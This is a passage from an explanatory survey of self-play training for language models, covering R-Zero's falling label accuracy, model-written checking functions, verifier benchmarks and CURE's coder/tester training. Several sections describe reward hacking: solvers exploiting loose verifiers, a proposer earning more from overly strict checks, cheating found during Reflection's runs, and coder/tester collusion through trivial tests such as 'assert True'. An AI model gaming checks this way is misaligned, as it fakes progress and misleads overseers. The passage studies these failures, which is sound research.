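Every model improved at every iteration, but the two Qwen models made most of their gains in the first, which accounted for 5.48 of the 4B model's 6.49 points and 4.21 of the 8B model's 5.51. The 4B model gained most on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions (14.7 points), and on the AMC and MATH problems (between 11 and 12 points each). Its score on the 2025 AIME competition, its hardest set, fell from 6.15 to 4.27.

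After one iteration, training the proposer added 3.7 points to the 4B model's score but only 1.5, 0.8 and 0.25 points to the scores of the other three models. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, it added 1.4 points for the plain 7B model.

Scores also rose on three tests outside mathematics, with the largest gains on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Huang and colleagues interpret this as reasoning skill that carries over from mathematics. However, training on questions from the untrained proposer raised OctoThinker-8B from 20.21 to 41.46 on MMLU-Pro, and the second and third iterations of R-Zero did not improve on that score. Training on its own mathematics questions is unlikely to have doubled the model's knowledge of other subjects. As with some of the Absolute Zero gains, part of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the format the test requires.

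Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, compare R-Zero with the Absolute Zero Reasoner on the same two Qwen3 models:

| Model and test average | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 42.58 | 46.42 | 49.07 |
| 4B, overall | 27.10 | 33.61 | 34.64 |
| 8B, mathematics | 49.18 | 52.68 | 54.69 |
| 8B, overall | 34.49 | 38.97 | 38.73 |

R-Zero leads the Absolute Zero Reasoner by two to three points in mathematics, which is unsurprising because R-Zero trains on mathematics and the Absolute Zero Reasoner trains on short programs. The 8B models are practically level on the overall average, in which mathematics counts for one quarter and the three general tests make up the rest. The comparison gives no sign that a majority vote provides a worse training signal than an interpreter over three iterations.

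In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B model on labelled mathematics problems, and it scored 2.35 points higher when R-Zero training had come first. In another, they removed the instruction to write only mathematics questions. The 8B model then scored about half a point higher on both mathematics and the general tests, while the 4B model scored very slightly lower. Voting seems able to label some questions outside mathematics without harming the result, though differences this small could be chance.

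### Removing the penalty and the filter

The ablations use the 4B model, and the mathematics score for the full system matches the result after one iteration.

| Version | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.06 | 30.41 |
| Proposer not trained | 44.36 | 26.32 |
| No penalty for similar questions | 45.76 | 27.56 |
| No filter | 47.35 | 24.26 |

Removing the similarity penalty lowered the mathematics score by 2.3 points, more than half the drop from leaving the proposer untrained. Without the penalty, the reward does not encourage the proposer to vary its questions once it has found one kind that splits the solver's answers evenly.

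Removing the filter lowered the mathematics score by only 0.7 points, even though the questions were mathematical, but lowered the general test score by more than 6. Huang and colleagues explain that without the filter the solver trains on ambiguous and badly posed questions, but such questions should harm mathematics at least as much. Leaving the proposer untrained caused the largest loss in mathematics, but removing the filter did more harm on the general tests, so the paper's claim that the untrained proposer caused the largest loss holds only for mathematics.

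### Where the text and the tables disagree

The scores above come from an earlier version of the paper and match its headline claim of 6.49 points. The current version has different scores for some tests, but its text still uses the old gains. Huang and colleagues also repeat the original 6.49 and 7.54 in the abstract published with the conference paper.

| Result | Stated in the text | From the current tables |
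|---|---|---|
| 4B model, gain in mathematics | 6.49 | 7.36 (42.57 to 49.93) |
| 8B model, gain in mathematics | 5.51 | 5.08 (48.64 to 53.72) |
| 4B model, gain on general tests | 7.54 | 4.81 (26.34 to 31.15) |
| 4B model, loss on general tests without the filter | over 6 | 4.46 (31.15 to 26.69) |

The mathematics averages differ because the AIME scores changed. The 4B base model's AIME 2025 score, for instance, is 6.15 in the earlier version and 10.3 in the later one.

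In the earlier tables, the general gain of 7.54 is the rise in the overall average, which includes mathematics. The gain on the three general tests alone is 7.89. For the 8B model, however, the text reports a gain of 3.81, which does exclude mathematics. In the later version, the individual scores in one appendix give the 4B base model a general average of 21.94 instead of 26.34, which would make the gain 9.21.

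The earlier table of general results also appears to contain a copying error. It lists OctoThinker-8B's starting mathematics average as 32.11, which is the model's AMC score. The correct average is 36.41, so the table overstates the model's overall improvement.

None of these discrepancies turns a gain into a loss. But the 4B model's final mathematics average changed by almost a point between versions, and several comparisons between self-play systems depend on differences not much larger than that.

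### The decline after the peak

Performance improved steadily over three iterations, but when Huang and colleagues continued the loop with models of different sizes, every model eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first iteration, and the 4B model peaked after the third.

Other groups have seen the same pattern. Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five iterations. Their 4B model's mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth, within half a point of its starting score. The 8B model also peaked and declined, but it kept most of its gain, scoring 53.1 after five iterations. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a third model as a judge, reports that R-Zero peaks at the second iteration. A larger model seems to delay and reduce the decline, but the iteration at which performance peaks varies between experiments.

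These runs are short. In R-Diverse, which Li and colleagues built on R-Zero, each iteration updates the proposer 5 times and the solver 15 times, so the solver gets only 75 updates over five iterations. The published settings for the Absolute Zero Reasoner list 500 steps.

Errors in the answer key are an obvious possible cause. To measure its accuracy, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each iteration of the 4B run and compared the pseudo-labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. VentureBeat reported at the time that accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. The current version of the paper adds a second check, using Google's Gemini, that covers a fourth iteration and gives lower figures throughout.

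| Iteration | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Solver's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.07 |
| 4 | not measured | 42% | past its peak |

The two judges differ by 14 points at the third iteration, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both show it falling steeply. According to Gemini, more than half the labels were wrong when the model reached its best score.

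Huang and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to harder questions. The solver from the first iteration answered 59% of the first set correctly, 53% of the second and 47% of the third. The untrained base model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44%, so the second set was, if anything, slightly easier for it than the first. With 200 questions in each set, a difference of four or five points could be due to chance.

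Harder questions may not be the only reason the votes became less accurate. The solver votes on each new set before training on it, so the base model should have labelled the first set and the solver from the second iteration the third. Their single answers were right about equally often, 48% and 45% of the time, but their majority votes were right 79% and 63% of the time. Voting corrects errors only when different attempts go wrong in different ways. The solver's mistakes had probably become more alike, as expected from training that rewards agreement, although a growing share of ambiguous questions could produce the same numbers.

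### Whether bad labels are enough to explain it

Wrong labels can ruin a self-play run. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) examines the effect of verifier errors while the proposer is still learning. Earlier research had found that a model trained on a fixed set of tasks recovers most of the usual gain even when up to 15% of the labels are wrong. In self-play, the damage compounds because bad tasks change what the proposer writes next. Performance on tasks like those in training collapsed at a noise level of 0.40, and the aggregate score at 0.70. R-Zero's labels reach a comparable error rate by the second or third iteration, depending on the judge. The comparison is loose because noise added in an experiment lacks the pattern of a model's own repeated mistakes.

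That experiment also found that problems appear in training before validation scores collapse. A similar delay could explain why R-Zero's scores kept rising while its labels deteriorated, so the timing alone doesn't rule out the labels as a cause of any later decline. Still, the relation between label accuracy and scores isn't simple, because the 4B model improved by a point over the same two iterations in which label accuracy dropped by 16 to 22 points.

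Huang and colleagues also consider factors other than label noise. The current version of their paper has an appendix titled "Beyond Label Noise" and cites research on model collapse, the deterioration that occurs when models train repeatedly on their own output.

The best evidence for a second cause comes from Li and colleagues, who found that R-Zero's proposer increasingly repeats itself. They had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier iterations. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's similarity penalty could not prevent this, because it compares only wording, and only within the current batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by writing 100 different questions in one batch and repeating them in the next.

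R-Diverse keeps the majority vote and adds a stronger penalty for repetition. Its 4B model was still improving after five iterations, when it scored 52.59 in mathematics, almost ten points above R-Zero at the same stage. Majority-vote labels therefore do not make a decline by the fourth iteration inevitable.

This is good evidence that labels are not the only cause, but it does not completely separate the two causes. The penalty changes which questions the proposer writes, so it may also change how many the solver labels correctly. R-Diverse also fills 30% of the solver's training set with questions from earlier iterations, whose labels are probably more accurate. But these older questions cannot account for most of the difference, since the system still scored 51.18 without them.

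Repetition and bad labels can also reinforce each other. If the proposer returns to a question that the solver has already learned to answer wrongly, the solver is more likely to vote for the same wrong answer again. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use information theory to argue that self-play keeps working only while the generated tasks contain something new that the model can learn.

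## Self-challenging agents: the model writes a checking function for each task

A majority vote only works if a program can compare the answers, and many useful tasks don't end in an answer. When a customer asks an online shop to return a skateboard, success is a change in the shop's database. A language model handles such requests as an agent, calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the proposer write a short program for each task that checks the outcome to see whether the agent succeeded. The paper appeared in June 2025, a month after the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Sukhbaatar, one of the co-authors, had led the work on Alice and Bob.

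### The four parts of a task

The proposer starts by exploring. For a retail task it receives a customer's ID, looks up that customer's details and orders, and can try out the shop's tools. It then writes a task in a format called Code-as-Task, which has four parts. One of the printed examples concerns the skateboard:

| Part | Content in the skateboard task |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Olivia Nguyen gives her name and email address and wants to return the skateboard from a numbered order, with the refund going to her PayPal account |
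| Verification function | Looks up the order and checks that the first item listed for return is the skateboard and that the refund goes to that PayPal account |
| Example solution | Calls to the shop's tools that make this return |
| Failure cases | Three close but wrong attempts, for example with another item or another payment account |

Every part of a task except the instruction is code. A program resets the database and keeps the task only if all the code runs and the checking function accepts the example solution and rejects every failure case. Otherwise, the proposer receives the error message and can revise the task. The example solution shows that the task is possible, as Alice's own actions did for her tasks.

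### What the filter catches and what it misses

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can reward an attempt that did not carry out the instruction (a false acceptance), or give no reward to one that did (a false rejection).

In one faulty retail task, the customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The function checks only that the order's status has changed to "item modified", so an agent could order the wrong bottle and still pass. The example solution can't expose this fault because it is correct and passes. A failure case that picks the wrong bottle also passes, which exposes the fault, and the filter discards the task.

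In another task, the agent must return a smart thermostat. The instruction gives the thermostat's item number and a PayPal account but nothing that identifies the customer, so the solver can't find the customer's account. The proposer has the order number from its exploration, so its example solution works and its failure cases fail. Because all the code is consistent, the filter keeps the task. Zhou and colleagues deleted order numbers from the retail instructions after generation so that the solver would have to look up the account first, and this may have contributed to the omission.

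The same gap in the filter also lets through functions that accept only the proposer's own solution. Suppose Olivia had asked for a refund without naming an account, but the function still required PayPal. An agent that sent the refund to her gift card would have followed the instruction and received no reward. The filter would keep this task too, because it tests the function on only one correct solution.

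The skateboard function, which Zhou and colleagues present as a good one, has a small gap. It checks only the first item on the return list, so an agent that also returned something Olivia wanted to keep could pass, unless one of the three failure cases happened to include that mistake.

Very few tasks get through. Zhou and colleagues measured the pass rates of Llama-3.1-8B as proposer while adding the parts one at a time:

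| Parts the proposer writes | Condition for keeping the task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and function | The function runs | 47.7% |
| Also an example solution | The function accepts the solution | 9.5% |
| Also failure cases | The function rejects all of them as well | 5.2% |

One of the researchers then read 50 of the solver's attempts at retail tasks for each version and judged whether the reward was right. (An appendix gives the number as 200 per version, which may be the total for all four versions, including the earlier method.) With a checking function alone, many attempts failed because the task was impossible. Often it referred to an order that did not exist. Adding the example solution removed most of these failures, but the function accepted wrong attempts more often.

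Selection causes that side effect. A function that accepts anything always accepts the example solution, while most sound functions fail the test because the proposer has made a mistake somewhere. If 30 of 1,000 proposals have a function that accepts anything, and 65 others pass with sound functions, the useless functions make up 3% of the proposals but 32% of the tasks that remain. These numbers are invented to match the 9.5% pass rate.

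With failure cases added, a sample of 50 attempts contained no false acceptances, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Many attempts at the remaining tasks still failed through no fault of the solver, mostly because the instructions were incomplete. Zhou and colleagues do not solve this problem. The person who judged the sample was a member of their team and could see the reward while judging.

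### One round of training

Llama-3.1-8B wrote the tasks, attempted them, and played the customer in the retail and airline tasks. The researchers collected 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts, or 15 per task. These totals seem to apply to each of the four environments, since the calculation environment alone used 800 tasks. For each environment, the researchers trained a separate model to imitate the attempts that the checking functions had accepted, a method called rejection fine-tuning.

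The comparison method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, came from an overlapping team. Its proposer sees only the tool documentation or the first web page, writes only an instruction, and leaves the same language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. All test tasks came from existing benchmarks:

| Environment | Before | Earlier method | Self-challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with tools | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
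| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail support | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline support | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, while the earlier method hardly changed it. Pass@4 also rose, from 27.9% to 41.3%, so the model also solved some tasks that it had previously failed in all four attempts. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, without this training, averaged 41.3% on single attempts.

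More than 60% of the gain comes from web browsing. Across the other three environments, the average rose from 10.6% to 16.3%. The web browsing tasks also make the least use of the new format, since under the printed prompt the proposer writes only a question and an expected answer, which is checked by string comparison. Calculation tasks are also checked against a reference answer. The model wrote real checking functions for retail and airline, which gained 4.1 and 1.7 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exploring an environment before writing tasks helps, and weaker evidence that functions written by an 8-billion-parameter model make good verifiers.

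Training barely improved results on the airline tasks, and Pass@4 stayed at 10%. Zhou and colleagues had removed 40% of the benchmark's airline tasks because an agent could pass them by doing nothing. The published percentages are consistent with 30 remaining tasks and four attempts at each. If so, training raised the number of successes from three to five out of 120.

A second experiment used the same kind of tasks but not the checking functions' verdicts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama demonstrated how to do the tasks, and the small model imitated every demonstration, successful or not. It averaged 32.2%, against 30.1% with tasks from the earlier method. The new method therefore led by 2.1 points, compared with 10.6 points when the verdicts determined what the model learned from. Accurate checking probably accounts for part of that difference, although a stronger model can also handle vague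 instructions better.

### What the gain depended on

In the calculation environment, the number of tasks mattered more than the number of attempts at each. Training on 200 tasks slightly lowered the test score, training on 400 raised it a little, and more attempts per task brought steady improvement only with 800 tasks. Success on the training tasks rose in every case, so a solver can improve on its training tasks without improving on the test.

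Results also depended on the training method. Rejection fine-tuning reached 31.8% on the calculation tasks. Methods that collect new attempts as the solver changes reached up to 43.2% but were less stable, and one GRPO run with poor settings fell abruptly to 0%.

Better tasks would have helped further. The researchers wrote five seed problems for each group of calculation tools, had Llama produce 800 similar ones, and inspected the results. Training on this set worked better than training on the model's own 800 tasks. But the researchers deliberately made the seeds resemble the test problems, so some of the advantage comes from familiarity. The set's reference answers came from a vote among 16 attempts, much as in R-Zero, though here people checked the tasks.

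Much of what the solver learned was specific to one environment, such as how a hotel-booking tool expects its inputs, or that a support agent should ask for an email address and postcode before opening an account. A single model trained on all four environments scored 23.0%, slightly below the 23.5% for separate models.

Zhou and colleagues never trained the proposer. The original Llama-3.1-8B wrote the tasks once, and the solver trained on that fixed set. Because the experiment ran for only one round, it can't show whether an improved model would write better tasks, whether the tasks would drift, or when the gains would level off. The proposer also had human help, since its retail prompt contained a complete worked task with a function, a solution and failure cases.

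### How accurate are model-written verifiers?

Llama-3.1-8B is weak at programming by 2026 standards. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models on writing verifiers for 222 existing agent tasks. The models were given each task's instruction and access to its environment, but no reference solution. The researchers then ran the verifiers on hidden solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid. The valid ones included alternative routes to the same result, and the invalid ones included near misses and deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

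| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). Changing the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, changed the scores considerably. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, accepted 75.8% of valid solutions and rejected 90.4% of invalid ones.

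The share of valid solutions that the models accepted varied widely by type of task. It averaged 79.2% when a verifier only had to check which tools an agent called and with what inputs, 40.2% for code changes, and 27.7% for tasks that depend on an interaction or the resulting state of a database, like the skateboard return.

GPT-6-astra, which ranked first in the common harness, also produced some of the clearest failures. For one banking task in Claude Code, it wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup the instructions allowed. Its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that lookup. For a retail task, its verifier identified office products using a keyword list that omitted headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

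Before submitting a verifier, the models could test it on their own solutions. Yin and colleagues read the records of 16 faulty verifiers to find out why this testing had not helped. In eight cases, the model tried only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, the model never got its verifier to accept a complete correct solution but submitted the verifier anyway. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split does not show how common each cause is.

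Most false rejections come from verifiers that reject everything. In the records of nine models, these verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections. In separate runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of its 222 verifiers rejected everything. The published averages imply that the remaining two thirds accepted more than 90% of valid solutions and rejected roughly 90% of invalid ones.

This makes the Code-as-Task filter look more valuable than it does from the headline figures alone, because a function that rejects everything cannot pass it. The filter would have caught the eight verifiers that never accepted a complete solution, but it would have missed the eight whose authors tested only what they already allowed.

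The percentages don't transfer directly to self-play. Yin and colleagues gave the models tasks that other people had written, whereas a proposer can choose tasks that are easy to check. They generated only one verifier per task and model. They also dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the benchmark's verifier or answer key, which they used as the standard of correctness, was faulty. In 35 of those tasks, the verifier counted skipped tests as passes.

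The pattern is different when an agent checks its own finished work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, compared ten command-line agents' checks with the official verdicts on their first complete solutions. The agents passed 90.25% of the correct solutions but caught only 61.43% of the incorrect ones. An agent that has misread a task will probably test for what it built, so its checks miss the error. A verifier written in advance, by contrast, has to anticipate solutions nobody has produced yet, and tends to reject too many of them.

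### What each error does to training

Under rejection fine-tuning, the solver trains only on attempts that the checking function accepts. If the function rejects a correct attempt, the solver loses a good example. If it accepts only one method of solving a task, the solver trains only on that method, though it isn't penalized for using others. Accepting a failed attempt does more direct harm, because the solver learns to imitate the failure.

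GRPO also learns from rejected attempts, so a false rejection can do active harm. Suppose four of a solver's eight attempts at a task are right:

| Verifier | Advantage of right attempts | Advantage of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +1 | −1 |
| Rejects two of the right attempts | +1.73 for two, −0.58 for two | −0.58 |
| Accepts two of the wrong attempts | +0.58 | +0.58 for two, −1.73 for two |
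| Rejects everything or accepts everything | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, training discourages two correct attempts just as strongly as the four wrong ones. In the third row, it encourages two wrong attempts as much as the correct ones. Rejecting everything is the most common verifier fault in VerifierBench, but it is also the least harmful to a solver trained with GRPO, because it wastes eight attempts but gives the solver no false training signal.

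False acceptances look rare in the table of models, but they make up a larger share of accepted attempts when the solver is weak. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, close to the rates for GPT-6-astra's usable verifiers, and the solver is right one time in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so nearly half the accepted attempts are wrong. Some of VerifierBench's invalid solutions were designed to deceive, so ordinary failures may be easier to reject, and Zhou and colleagues found no false acceptances in their sample. But training reinforces whatever earns reward, so a loophole the solver finds once can become its usual method.

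Training the proposer would add another problem, because it could get a higher reward for a bad check than for a good one. Under the reward used for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the proposer gets 0.2 for a task that the solver gets right 80% of the time. If an overly strict checking function rejects half of those correct attempts, the measured solve rate drops to 40% and the proposer's reward rises to 0.6.

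### Improving the checks

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve the verifiers without changing the model. Three of them also worked on VerifierBench. They added three things to an existing coding harness: a list of the evidence available to the verifier, a library of 19,603 domain rules taken mostly from existing expert rubrics, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong.

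The researchers measured agreement with the official verifiers on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), counting a missing verdict as an error. With the model GLM-5.2, agreement rose from 0.563 to 0.787 on the customer-service tasks they had used to tune the system. Agreement fell to 0.250 when they removed the principles but kept the evidence list and the rules, because the model used the extra information to write more conditions and rejected more correct attempts. On a set of command-line tasks not used for tuning, agreement reached 0.465, against 0.387 for the best unmodified harness.

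The improved verifiers' main fault was still that they were too strict. On the command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers, which are mostly written by people, tended instead to accept wrong solutions. The gains also depended on the model, since GPT-5.6-sol wrote better verifiers in OpenAI's own harness on all three execution-based benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues could compare. They have not yet used any of these verifiers to train a model, so it is unknown whether higher agreement leads to better training.

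Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes similar checks in a commercial training run. The tasks for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, came from vendors and public collections as well as automated pipelines, so its training was not self-play. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. Each command-line task had to give full reward to a reference solution and no reward to a script that did nothing, each in five out of five runs. These tests correspond to the example solution and the failure cases in Code-as-Task.

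Reflection also took two steps that go beyond that format. For the command-line tasks, it built an adversarial agent that tried to earn full reward with an inadequate solution, and it removed every task on which the agent succeeded. This agent searches for mistakes beyond those the proposer thought of when writing the three fixed failure cases. For software tasks, another agent looked for instructions that allow several reasonable solutions when the verifier accepts only some of them. Where practical, this agent wrote and ran an alternative solution. Code-as-Task does not test a second correct solution in this way.

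Reflection also discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly. This removes verifiers that reject everything, but also some tasks that are merely hard. The company acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. A self-play system has no stronger model to use, so it would have to run such tests with the model it is training or an earlier copy. Even with these filters, Reflection kept finding new forms of cheating during its training runs and removed the affected tasks each time.

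## Training a coder and a unit tester together

Zhou and colleagues did not train the model that wrote their checking functions. Training can improve the checks too, as long as there is a way to tell which ones are bad. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this for short programs, rather than whole software repositories, in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025). Their method, CURE, trains one language model in two roles. As coder, it writes programs for a given problem. As tester, it writes unit tests for the same problem, each an input paired with its expected output.

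Writing a test can be much easier than solving the problem. A problem may require a fast method for very long lists, but the tester can choose a list of four numbers and work out the answer by hand.

### Running every program on every test

For each training problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The system runs every program on each of these tests and on the problem's ground-truth tests, which come with the dataset. It records a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.

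A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. If *B<sub>j,l</sub>* is the result of program *j* on ground-truth test *l*, and the problem has *t* such tests, then

$$R_{\text{program } j} = \sum_{l=1}^{t} B_{j,l}$$

The model's own tests do not appear in this formula. They affect the coder only indirectly, because the same model plays both roles.

To reward the tests, the system first labels a program right if it passes every ground-truth test and wrong otherwise. Let *w* be the number of wrong programs and *b<sub>k</sub>* the number of them that pass generated test *k*. Let *a<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if every right program passes the test and 0 if any right program fails it. Then

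$$R_{\text{test } k} = a_k w - b_k$$

A test that accepts all the right programs earns one point for every wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects even one right program loses a point for every wrong program it accepts. (The formula in the paper computes *a<sub>k</sub>* over all the programs, which would make it zero whenever any program was wrong. The explanation beside it makes clear that only the right ones should count.)

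Suppose the problem is to print the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the ground-truth tests use the lists [2, 8], [6, 1, 4] and [7, 7, 2]. The model writes four programs and three tests:

| Program | Useful test: [3, 5, 5] → 3 | Trivial test: [1, 2] → 1 | Wrong test: [9, 4, 9] → 9 | Program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second from the end | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
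| B: scans the list and keeps the two largest distinct values | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| C: sorts without removing duplicates, takes the second from the end | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| D: takes the second-last item without sorting | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
| **Test's reward** | **+2** | **0** | **−1** | |

The useful test accepts both right programs and rejects both wrong ones. The trivial test accepts everything and gets a reward of zero. The wrong test should expect 4, but it fails to account for duplicates. Program C makes the same mistake, so it passes this test. GRPO compares the three rewards and assigns advantages of about +1.34 to the useful test, −0.27 to the trivial test and −1.07 to the wrong test, so training slightly discourages even the trivial test.

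The tester learns only from problems where some of the coder's programs are right and others are wrong. If all 16 programs are right, every test earns zero reward. If none is right, a test that rejects them all earns the most reward, whether or not its expected output is correct.

### When more tests help

After training, the model can also write several programs and several tests for a new problem and submit the program that passes the most tests, a method called best-of-N. Wang and colleagues worked out when this method favours a correct program over an incorrect one.

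Their model of the situation has three probabilities. A generated test is right with probability *p<sub>u</sub>*. A wrong program passes a right test with probability *p*<sub>01</sub> and a wrong test with probability *p*<sub>00</sub>. A right program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. On any one test, the right program therefore gains a point on the wrong program with probability *p<sub>u</sub>*(1 − *p*<sub>01</sub>), and loses a point with probability (1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*)*p*<sub>00</sub>. Its average lead per test is

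$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If *μ* is positive, the chance that the correct program scores higher approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. With *m* tests, that chance is at least 1 − *e*<sup>−*μ*²*m*/8</sup>.

Suppose half the tests are right, and a wrong program passes 40% of the right tests and 10% of the wrong ones. Then *μ* = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. With one test, the right program finishes ahead only 30% of the time, because the two usually tie. With 16 tests, it finishes ahead about 95% of the time. The bound guarantees only 12%, so it is far too loose to show how many tests are enough. If only a tenth of the tests are right, *μ* = 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03, and the wrong program becomes more likely to finish ahead as tests are added.

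The test reward comes from the same expression. For a single test, *a<sub>k</sub>* estimates *p<sub>u</sub>*, the share of wrong programs failing the test estimates 1 − *p*<sub>01</sub>, and the share passing it estimates *p*<sub>00</sub>. Substituting these into *μ* and multiplying by *w* gives *a<sub>k</sub>w* − *b<sub>k</sub>*.

A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that accepts all the right programs. In the example, the trivial test would then get the same reward as the useful one. Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with this simpler reward for 100 steps. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the right tests and 14.7% of the wrong tests, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

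The proof assumes that the tests err independently, but tests from one model are often wrong in the same way. If the tester regularly fails to account for duplicates, program C will pass most of the wrong tests, so *μ* can be negative for C even though it is positive for most wrong programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection can fail when problems are ambiguous or have only two possible outputs. With yes-or-no answers, a wrong test expects the opposite of the correct answer, so any program that gets that input wrong passes the test.

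### The gains and what CURE was given

Wang and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 350 steps and tested them on five sets of programming problems. Accuracy on single attempts rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and best-of-N accuracy, with 16 programs and 16 tests, by 9.0 points. These are the averages over the five sets:

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
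|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program correct | 30.2% | 34.5% | 35.8% | 42.1% |
| Best of 16 programs correct | 36.5% | 45.8% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| Generated test correct | 27.3% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 82.9% |

The accuracy of the unit tests roughly doubled, which probably explains why best-of-N selection improved more than single attempts did. When the researchers trained only the coder, the tests did not become more accurate and best-of-N improved less. Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons at length before answering, gained only about 1.5 points on single attempts after 50 steps, though it started at 63.4%. Its tests became much more accurate, and its responses when writing tests became about 35% shorter.

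CURE is only partly self-play. The researchers took its 4,500 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, instead of having the model invent them. They describe the method as working without ground-truth code, and it does not need reference solutions, but it does need ground-truth tests. Those tests alone determine the coder's reward, so the coder's half of CURE is ordinary RLVR. The system also uses them to determine which programs count as correct when it rewards the tester. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), separates what a tester needs when it runs from what its training required. CURE's tester needs only the problem description when it runs, but its training needed a trusted test suite for every problem.

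### A trained tester as the only reward

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps, with tests written by the tester trained from Qwen3-4B as the only source of reward. The model improved about as much at writing both programs and tests as a copy trained on ground-truth tests.

This shows that generated tests can be accurate enough to train on, but not that a model can do without ground truth, because the tester had already learned from ground-truth tests. The tester was also based on a model that was much better at programming than the one it was training. Before any CURE training, Qwen3-4B solved 63.4% of the benchmark problems on average, compared with 35.8% for the larger Qwen2.5 model. The experiment is therefore closer to a strong model grading a weaker one than to self-play. Wang and colleagues leave training without any labelled data to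 future work.

### Why a coder and tester might collude

CURE rewards its coder for passing ground-truth tests, so the coder can't benefit from easy generated tests. If generated tests set the coder's reward instead, a test that every program passes, such as `assert True`, would earn the coder the full reward. If the tester were also rewarded when programs pass, both roles would earn more from easy tests. Training would then make such tests more common, and the rewards would rise without any improvement in the programs. Researchers call this collusion, though it can happen without planning because training reinforces whatever earned each role a reward.

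Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that even if the coder and tester get opposite rewards, a model that plays both roles could write weak tests for its own code when the tester can see the program. The model's gain as coder would make up for its loss as tester.

How likely a coder and tester that share weights are to collude depends on how the algorithm combines their rewards. Suppose the coder earns the share of tests passed, *p*, and the tester earns 1 − *p*. If the algorithm adds these rewards, the total is always 1, so the model gains nothing by writing harder tests. Any extra reward for correct tests then favours easy tests, which are more likely to be correct. But if the algorithm compares tests only with other tests, as CURE does, a weak test still scores below a strong one, and the coder's reward cannot make up the difference. Shared weights alone are a much weaker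 reason to expect collusion than adding the rewards together.

There is better evidence about the case where the tester is rewarded for agreeing with the coder. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model in both roles and rewarded each test for accepting a program that the system had classified as correct. A test that checks nothing, such as `assert True`, would earn this reward, so they added a second one based on mutation testing. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing one operator with another, and the test earns more reward for each altered version it rejects.

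Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct improved from 34.7% to 42.2% on programming problems with the mutation reward, but only to 35.3% without it. The other two models, a 1.5B and a 4B, were less affected and kept about 40% and 54% of their gains without it. Fan and colleagues think trivial tests probably explain the difference. These results show that rewarding agreement alone can waste much of the training, although they don't show that one role deliberately helps the other.

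### Code-A1 trains two opposing models

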